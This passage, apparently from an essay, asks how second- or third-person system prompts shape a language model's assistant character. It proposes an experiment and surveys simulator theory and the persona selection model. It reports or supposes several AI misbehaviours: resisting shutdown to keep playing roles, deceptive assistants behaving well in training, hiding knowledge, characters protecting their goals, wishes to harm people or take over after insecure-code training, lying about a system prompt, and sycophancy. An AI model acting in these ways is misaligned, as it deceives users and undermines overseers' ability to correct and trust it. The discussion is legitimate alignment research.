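| Command | "You must answer in at most two sentences and admit when you are unsure." | "The assistant must answer in at most two sentences and admit when it is unsure." |

All four ask for the same behavior, and none adds a name or a job. Software can count the sentences, and questions with no known answer can test whether the model admits doubt. If S is the share of replies that follow the prompt, the effect of person is the average of the differences in the two rows:

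Effect of person = [(S for "You answer" − S for "The assistant answers") + (S for "You must" − S for "The assistant must")] ÷ 2

Suppose, with invented figures, that the descriptions score 0.80 in the second person and 0.76 in the third, and the commands score 0.90 and 0.89. On average, the second person scores 0.025 higher than the third, and commands score 0.115 higher than descriptions. A developer who replaced "The assistant answers" with "You must answer" would see a gain of 0.14, most of it unrelated to the pronoun.

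Each of the four prompts needs several paraphrases, with the same changes made to all four. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tried three versions of "You are a native speaker" of a language. The main results held, but some smaller effects were significant with one version and not with another. Researchers could base their overall design on *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which crossed eight kinds of instruction with three levels of clarity and three paraphrases, and added a condition with no system prompt, for a total of 73 set-ups per model.

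The title of that study also suggests testing harmless requests alongside harmful ones. If a wording makes a model refuse more harmful requests, the model may have become better at recognizing them or just more likely to refuse any request, and researchers can't tell which from harmful requests alone.

The effect of wording may be small, so experiments need many replies to detect it. If about 80% of replies follow the prompt, researchers need roughly 6,300 replies per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points. Using the same questions with every wording would reduce that number, because some questions are harder than others whichever prompt is used.

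Base models have no system message, so they need a different set-up. The prompt can go above a plain transcript with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". The tuned version of the same model should get both this transcript and its normal chat template. Comparing the two models on the transcript shows the effect of tuning, and comparing the tuned model's results in the two formats shows the effect of the template. Some of the transcripts should use "AI:" instead of "Assistant:", because third-person prompts also contain the word "assistant" and the matching label gives them an advantage.

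A further control would describe the user instead of the assistant, as in "The user answers in at most two sentences." If the assistant's replies become as short as when the prompt describes the assistant, the model is responding to the words about length without connecting them to a speaker. Researchers could run this control on models that internally mark their own turns and on models that don't, to see whether the mark helps the model apply the description to the right speaker.

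The choice of tuned models would also affect the result. Anthropic trains Claude on a long third-person description of Claude, while Microsoft trained Orca on many examples with "You are an AI assistant" in the system message. If each model did better with the grammatical person used in its training, familiarity would be the most likely explanation. To confirm this, researchers could tune two copies of one base model on identical conversations, one with second-person system messages and the other with third-person ones, and then test both on all four prompts.

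## How simulator theorists interpreted the change

When "You are a helpful assistant" became a stock phrase, some writers on AI already regarded a language model as a simulator that writes characters. A third-person preface fits that theory because it openly introduces a character. These writers disagree about what developers are doing when they address the character as "you" instead, and much of the disagreement is about how far instruction tuning changed the model.

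Few simulator theorists have discussed the pronoun itself. Their claims are mostly about models and characters in general, so their views on "You are" mostly have to be inferred. *The pronoun problem in agent identity* does discuss it directly. It points out that developers put enormous effort into the content of system prompts and almost none into their grammar. In "You are Aria, a personal AI agent", someone else is speaking and giving the model its identity and purpose. The paper calls the second person "not neutral" because it carries a theory of what an agent is.

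### janus's argument

In 2022, janus published an essay that proposed the name "simulator" for models trained to predict text. Researchers had been trying to fit GPT-3 into older categories, such as an agent that pursues a goal or an oracle that gives true answers. janus thought these categories described characters GPT-3 could write rather than GPT-3 itself. The part of the argument relevant to prompts has three premises.

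1. Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token of existing text. The model's own writing has no consequences during this training, so it has no reason to develop preferences about them.
2. The text comes from people with many incompatible aims. A model that predicts all of them can write a character with any aim, and that aim belongs to the character.
3. The text so far determines which character appears and what it wants. A prompt is the part of that text a developer controls.

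Simulator theorists concluded that a prompt sets up a character rather than instructing an agent. When an order works, it is because the text now contains a character who would carry it out. janus applied this to InstructGPT as well, treating instruction following as one small part of the behavior a model learns from human writing.

An analogy with physics explains the second premise. The laws of physics govern everything in a student's brain, but when the student fails an exam, nobody concludes that those laws haven't mastered the course. Another student, subject to the same laws, may pass. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer from GPT-3 shows what one character knew after one prompt, and a different prompt might produce a character who knows more.

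The essay contains a second-person prompt that begins "you are a desperate smuggler" and describes a job moving radioactive material across several borders. The model continues it with plans for bribes and visas. janus treats the prompt as another description of a situation and does not comment on the pronoun. GPT-3 generated parts of the essay from janus's outline, so janus may not have written the example.

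janus also considered whether someone might be behind the characters. The writer Gwern Branwen had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. janus replied that such an agent should want its text to be easy to predict and should resist being shut down, since it could then play no more roles. Pre-training doesn't encourage either, and janus had seen no evidence of a player. (janus later added that Gwern's view was subtler than the remark suggested.)

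This disagreement affects how to understand "You are", although neither of them drew that conclusion. If there is a player, "You are a desperate smuggler" can cast the player in a role, as when Callum tells Roberta that she is the Ruthless Queen. If there isn't, there is no performer to address, and the sentence can work only as a description of the smuggler.

A reviewer on the forum LessWrong later called the essay's core thesis wrong. In the reviewer's view, a simulator predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and language models often can't be doing that. For example, some web pages print a hash, a scrambled code computed from a message, followed by the message. The person who made the page had the message first. Imitating that person's steps would not help a model work out the message from the hash, so it would have to solve the problem another way.

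Defenders replied that janus had meant a more modest claim: the text is what moves forward, one token at a time, and the model supplies the rule for each step. The three premises require only this claim. But it is also true of every tuned model, whatever it was trained to write, so it can't be used to determine what instruction tuning changed.

Tuning puts the first premise in doubt. Once developers reward a model for whole answers that people like, its own writing does have consequences in training. janus recognized this in 2022 and listed the effect of such training among the essay's open questions.

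### A new kind of document

On the most conservative interpretation, nothing basic changed. A tuned model still continues documents, and it has learned that a document opening with "You are" will feature an assistant. Murray Shanahan defended a view like this in 2023 with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, who had written the 2021 paper on prompt programming. They described a chatbot as playing a role, which lets people say what the role "believes" without attributing human beliefs to the model.

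Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds compared a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start and keeps to it, but a chatbot may never choose one. Its answers rule out more and more objects, and when it has to reveal the answer, it names one that still fits. If the user regenerates the last reply, it may name a different one. They thought a prompt likewise narrows the range of possible characters without picking out a single individual for "you" to refer to.

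By January 2025, the data scientist Colin Fraser had put the point more bluntly, writing that Claude "is not a real guy" but a character in stories that a model writes. In Fraser's account, the user and the model write a transcript together, with the model writing Claude's part. Fraser called the model "the Shoggoth", after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and suggested that all it wants, if it wants anything, is to produce text likely to please the people who rate its answers. This goes beyond janus's argument, because raters play no part in training a model only to predict text.

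Ben Schmidt's *You've never talked to a language model* (2023), published during the excitement about Bing's Sydney, argued that a language model predicts both sides of a conversation without distinguishing either as its own. It writes only the chatbot's side because the software stops it from writing the other. Schmidt compared language models to chess engines. If someone turned the board around in the middle of a game, two human players would be confused for a while, but two engines would carry on as before. On this view, Sydney's prompt was a note to an author about the kind of character a good chatbot would be.

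Part of Schmidt's account is out of date, because Li and colleagues found that some recent chat models can tell the assistant's messages from the user's. This doesn't refute Schmidt's broader claim, since a model that recognizes the assistant's messages could still be an author who has learned which part to write.

The difference between author and character is easier to see with a model that people can run themselves. *llms screenwriters vs characters* (2025) notes that a user with direct access to Llama or DeepSeek can save the state of a conversation, change something in it and let the chatbot continue from the altered version. The character has no control over this and no memory of it. Commercial chatbots don't offer that level of access, so it is natural to think that the character is all there is.

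The best evidence for this reading comes from removing the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, without markers for the user's turn. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the settings of a programming notebook, as though the request were a string stored in a file. Something similar can happen inside the chat format. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, apparently because programmers use that expression as a placeholder in code that calls Anthropic's models.

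A polite request already addresses the model directly, but here a strongly tuned model treated it as a document. This suggests that much of the effect of "You are" comes from the format around it. A LessWrong commenter concluded that a system prompt should resemble the opening of the kind of text one wants. The commenter also noted that tuned models occasionally slip into other genres, for example by answering a medical question with "that happened to me too", as a stranger on a web forum might.

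But the claim that nothing basic changed is too strong. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a human offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The text breaks off in the human's turn just after "it came up". The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

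The researchers tried 50 versions, pairing five tasks that Claude likes with five that it dislikes and swapping which one went with heads. The tuned model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred, while the base model gave heads and tails about the same probability. There is no reason to expect coins in ordinary text to land in the assistant's favor. The coin flip was also outside the assistant's turn, so tuning had changed how the model wrote the rest of the scene as well as the character's lines.

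### A character with little in it

In the essay *the void*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) accepted that the model writes a character but argued that developers never properly decided who that character was supposed to be. In 2021, Anthropic used a preface to prompt a base model to write the lines of an AI assistant unlike any that existed, so the training data contained no example to copy. The preface and its samples supplied some of the character's manners, and the model had to make up the rest. Later models could also draw on what people had written about earlier chatbots, including complaints and predictions of disaster.

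A commenter on *the void* had been drafting a similar argument, in which someone asks you to write one side of a dialogue as a "xyzzy", a species of alien. You learn about the climate of its planet, how it evolved and what it commonly says, but you still don't know its favorite video game, how it takes being teased or why it talks to humans at all. So you make something up and build on it, as people do in improvised theater.

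If this is right, the move from "The assistant is" to "You are" did not solve the main problem. A short second-person prompt gives the model even less information about the assistant than the 2021 preface did, and relies on training to have supplied the rest. The word "you" may also hide the problem from the developer, since people usually assume that whoever they are addressing already exists.

nostalgebraist's advice to developers, given in reply to readers, was to write the character out in full. The assistant should know that it is an AI and that it runs on a language model, roughly as a program runs on a computer. But it shouldn't think of itself as the language model. That confuses the simulator with the simulacrum, and it is also uninformative. A model trying to write what a next-token predictor would say has learned nothing about the speaker's tastes or values.

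OpenAI's prompt "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI" identifies the assistant with the language model, which nostalgebraist warns against. The earlier prompt, "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI," did the same. Changing the grammatical person of either prompt would not help, because it would still call the assistant a large language model.

Several readers thought the essay exaggerated how empty the assistant character is. Chris Leong commented that there is "less of a void these days", because companies now write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. This is a fair point about Claude, whose constitution describes its character at length. It applies less well to a small open model whose developer supplies little more than "You are a helpful assistant".

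Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted that the emptiness was unique to AI. Being "Richard" doesn't tell him what to think of an essay, so he constructs an opinion that fits what he believes about himself, such as that he is polite and seeks the truth. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and gradually work it out. *Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025) made a related argument from improvised acting and from the way people change their speech to suit their company. Kind wrote that even when people speak as themselves, they are speaking as a character they have chosen.

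On this view, second-person address looks ordinary. Parents tell a child "You're a kind boy" partly in the hope of making it true, and the child grows into the description. Another commenter thought the comparison was limited because people have needs before they have a character, and those needs affect which characters they adopt or reject. A language model has no such needs, in this commenter's view, so it would never try to overcome a prejudice unless it had learned from stories of people who did.

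Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but thought it gave too much weight to what people write about AI. If there were only two possible characters, one good and one bad, more public discussion of dangerous AI might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, where two bits is a factor of four. Training after pre-training shifts the odds far more, so it decides which character the model plays.

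The reply in the comments was that training pressure may not distinguish an honest assistant from a deceptive one that behaves well in training, because both would give the same answers and earn the same reward. What the model has read could then determine which of them it becomes. The same reasoning applies to a system prompt, since "You are honest" could introduce either character.

As a test, one reader proposed training a base model to imitate a real, well-documented person. If chatbots behave strangely because their character is thinly described, this model should behave less strangely. nostalgebraist had once run a blog bot called Frank, trained on nostalgebraist's own posts, but didn't consider it a clean experiment, partly because its early versions used GPT-2.

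### One stable character

Training might have tied the model so firmly to a single character that addressing it is no longer a fiction. "You" would then already have a regular referent before the developer writes a prompt. No simulator theorist seems to have put it quite this way, but janus's later work comes closest.

The compiler of a printed volume of janus's early essays writes in its preface that the new training upset some of janus's frameworks. Developers had begun to reward models for acting as one stable, coherent personality, so the theory of pure predictors no longer covered what they built. janus had to start again, and has since worked mainly on the personalities and welfare of chat models. The compiler also recalls an attempt in janus's shared house in 2023 to get the base version of GPT-4 to play a truly helpful assistant. The character was hard to keep stable, which suggests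 that tuning supplied something a prompt alone could not.

In 2025, janus commented on nostalgebraist's essay with a hypothetical case in which base models trained on recent web text tend to imitate Sydney whenever they act as chatbots. If a developer penalized every mention of Sydney, the model would still know about it and might learn to hide what it knows. Later models could conclude that they are all secretly like Sydney and have to conceal it.

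janus preferred to train the successor to acknowledge the influence and set itself apart. The comment includes a sample of what such a model might think, in the first person: "I can and have chosen to be a different being". The same passage has the model say that it is a different model with different training. In 2022, janus had insisted on separating the network from the characters it writes, but this "I" has a training history, which belongs to the network, and makes choices, which belong to a character. janus didn't announce a change of mind about the distinction. The sample does suggest that, for a tuned model, janus no longer found it necessary to keep the two apart in every sentence.

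David Krueger, an AI researcher, suggested why the simulator account might become less accurate over time. Training seems to concentrate a model on one default character. Some characters might then make the model more likely to keep writing them, or behave during training in ways that protect their own goals, and those that did so most aggressively would gain influence. Krueger called these thoughts half-baked, but they describe how a character could come to shape the model that writes it, which would have to happen for the distinction between simulator and simulacrum to break down.

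A commenter whose reply began "Ok, but RL" raised a different objection, based on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its output. The example was a model that training had pushed toward ending every story with a wedding party. Such a model does not have to keep inferring from the text where the story is going, because it can build toward the wedding from the start. If a tuned assistant works like this, it does little to infer who the assistant is, and the picture of a writer puzzling over a thin character sketch is wrong. "You are a helpful assistant" would then mostly trigger behavior that training had already built.

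The commenter also blamed sycophancy on reinforcement learning. Another participant cited studies in which base models were already sycophantic. In one, 1,000 steps of training on human ratings changed measured sycophancy by less than 5%. The commenter conceded much of the point. A third participant then objected that newer training could have larger effects, and that OpenAI had itself blamed such training for an episode in which ChatGPT became excessively flattering. Base models from after 2023 are also awkward evidence, because their training data contains so much chatbot output. Tuned models inherit a good deal of their sycophancy from pre-training, but heavy training on users' approval can add to it.

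Lu and colleagues' research on what they call the Assistant Axis gives the most direct evidence of how stable the default character is. They studied how chat models represent many different characters in their activations and found a direction that separates the assistant from the others. According to Marks and colleagues, the default assistant sits at one extreme, close to helpful human professionals. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model's activations in the opposite direction, the model no longer seemed to identify as an AI assistant.

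Even without such interference, some kinds of conversation, including emotional ones, caused the model to drift away from the assistant's end of the axis and behave less like an assistant. A system prompt that says "You are patient" stays in the text, but the character it describes may have changed fifty messages into a distressing conversation. The default character is strong and has a definite location on the axis, which supports the idea that "you" usually refers to something in particular, but not that it always refers to the same character.

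Lu and colleagues found the same axis in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Tuning therefore selected a kind of character the models had already learned in pre-training, roughly as janus's original theory would predict.

In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist reports that the characters of newer assistants seem less coherent than those of older ones, even as the models become more capable. Older chat models had a narrower, more repetitive manner. This is one experienced user's impression, but if it holds up, the case for a single stable "you" was stronger for the chatbots of 2023 than it is now.

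### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave the simulator view its most developed form for tuned models. In their persona selection model, a language model learns to write many characters during pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim the idea is original, and they list janus, Shanahan and nostalgebraist among those who had said similar things. Their contribution was to derive predictions about training from it.

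To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give answer y to input x. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, which they consider somewhat too strong, this works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character | x) × P(y | x, character)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model assigns a probability of 0.98 to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 0.02 to its being a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the careful programmer writes something insecure with probability 0.01 and the malicious one with probability 0.5. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice rises from 0.02 to about 0.51. If the user had instead asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and both programmers would supply it with probability 0.9, the probability of malice would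 stay at 0.02 after an insecure answer.

In experiments, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the prompt in each training example asked for insecure code. In a 2025 comment on nostalgebraist's essay, Marks had similarly proposed that developers give a model a "hall pass" for bad behavior they can't avoid rewarding.

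These results show that the words around an answer affect what the answer reveals about the speaker. The same principle applies to system prompts. A developer who wants a model to keep its system prompt secret could train it either to deny having one or to say that it can't share it. Both responses keep the secret, but the denial is a lie, so Marks and colleagues expect training on it to produce an Assistant that is more willing to lie about other things.

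Simulator theorists don't discuss grammatical person. In their account, "You are patient" and "The assistant is patient" both give information about the Assistant, and should have much the same effect on a model that connects each sentence with the Assistant's turns. Any difference would come from what else the wording implies. The role named in the prompt could matter more than the pronoun. When Claude ran a small shop under a prompt that began "You are the owner of a vending machine", it promised to deliver a customer's order in person and described its outfit as a navy blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute such claims to the human characters that the Assistant draws on. The prompt may have contributed, because shop owners in the training text are people.

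The persona selection model leaves open whether anything besides the Assistant has aims. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities, which have different consequences for a prompt such as "You are honest". The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

| View | What has aims | What "You are honest" would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shoggoth | The model, which plays the Assistant for purposes of its own | An honest character that the model could still drop or misuse |
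| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters, as well as the characters | Honest characters, but possibly a misleading choice of who answers |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who plays the Assistant | A direction to a performer, who may not follow it faithfully |
| Author | The writer of a story about the Assistant, or the story's own direction | An honest character whom the plot may later corrupt |
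| Operating system | Only the Assistant and other characters | An honest character, with nothing behind it to interfere |

The router is the least familiar of these. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that can write two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know what happened and Alice never answers the question. An instruction to be honest, whether in the second or third person, would not change this, because both characters already follow it.

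Both views can explain the coin-flip experiment. Someone who believes in the shoggoth can say that the model itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences. Someone who holds the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other parts of the text, and that all the aims are still the Assistant's. The notebook Claude wrote instead of a poem is evidence against the strongest versions of the shoggoth view. A model with settled goals of its own might be expected to show them outside the chat format, but the model usually just continues the document.

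Marks and colleagues have two general reasons for thinking that the Assistant accounts for most of a tuned model's behavior. Later training may mainly bring out abilities the model already has, and adapting an existing character earns the reward more easily than developing new aims from scratch. In one comparison of base and tuned models, fewer than 1% of the internal features were specific to the tuned version, and such features often concerned refusals or the chat template.

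However, programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so any aims they have did not come from a character. Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could produce something similar in a language model. Companies increased post-training substantially during 2025, and the researchers had not noticed their theory becoming a worse guide to how assistants behave, though they thought it might in the future.
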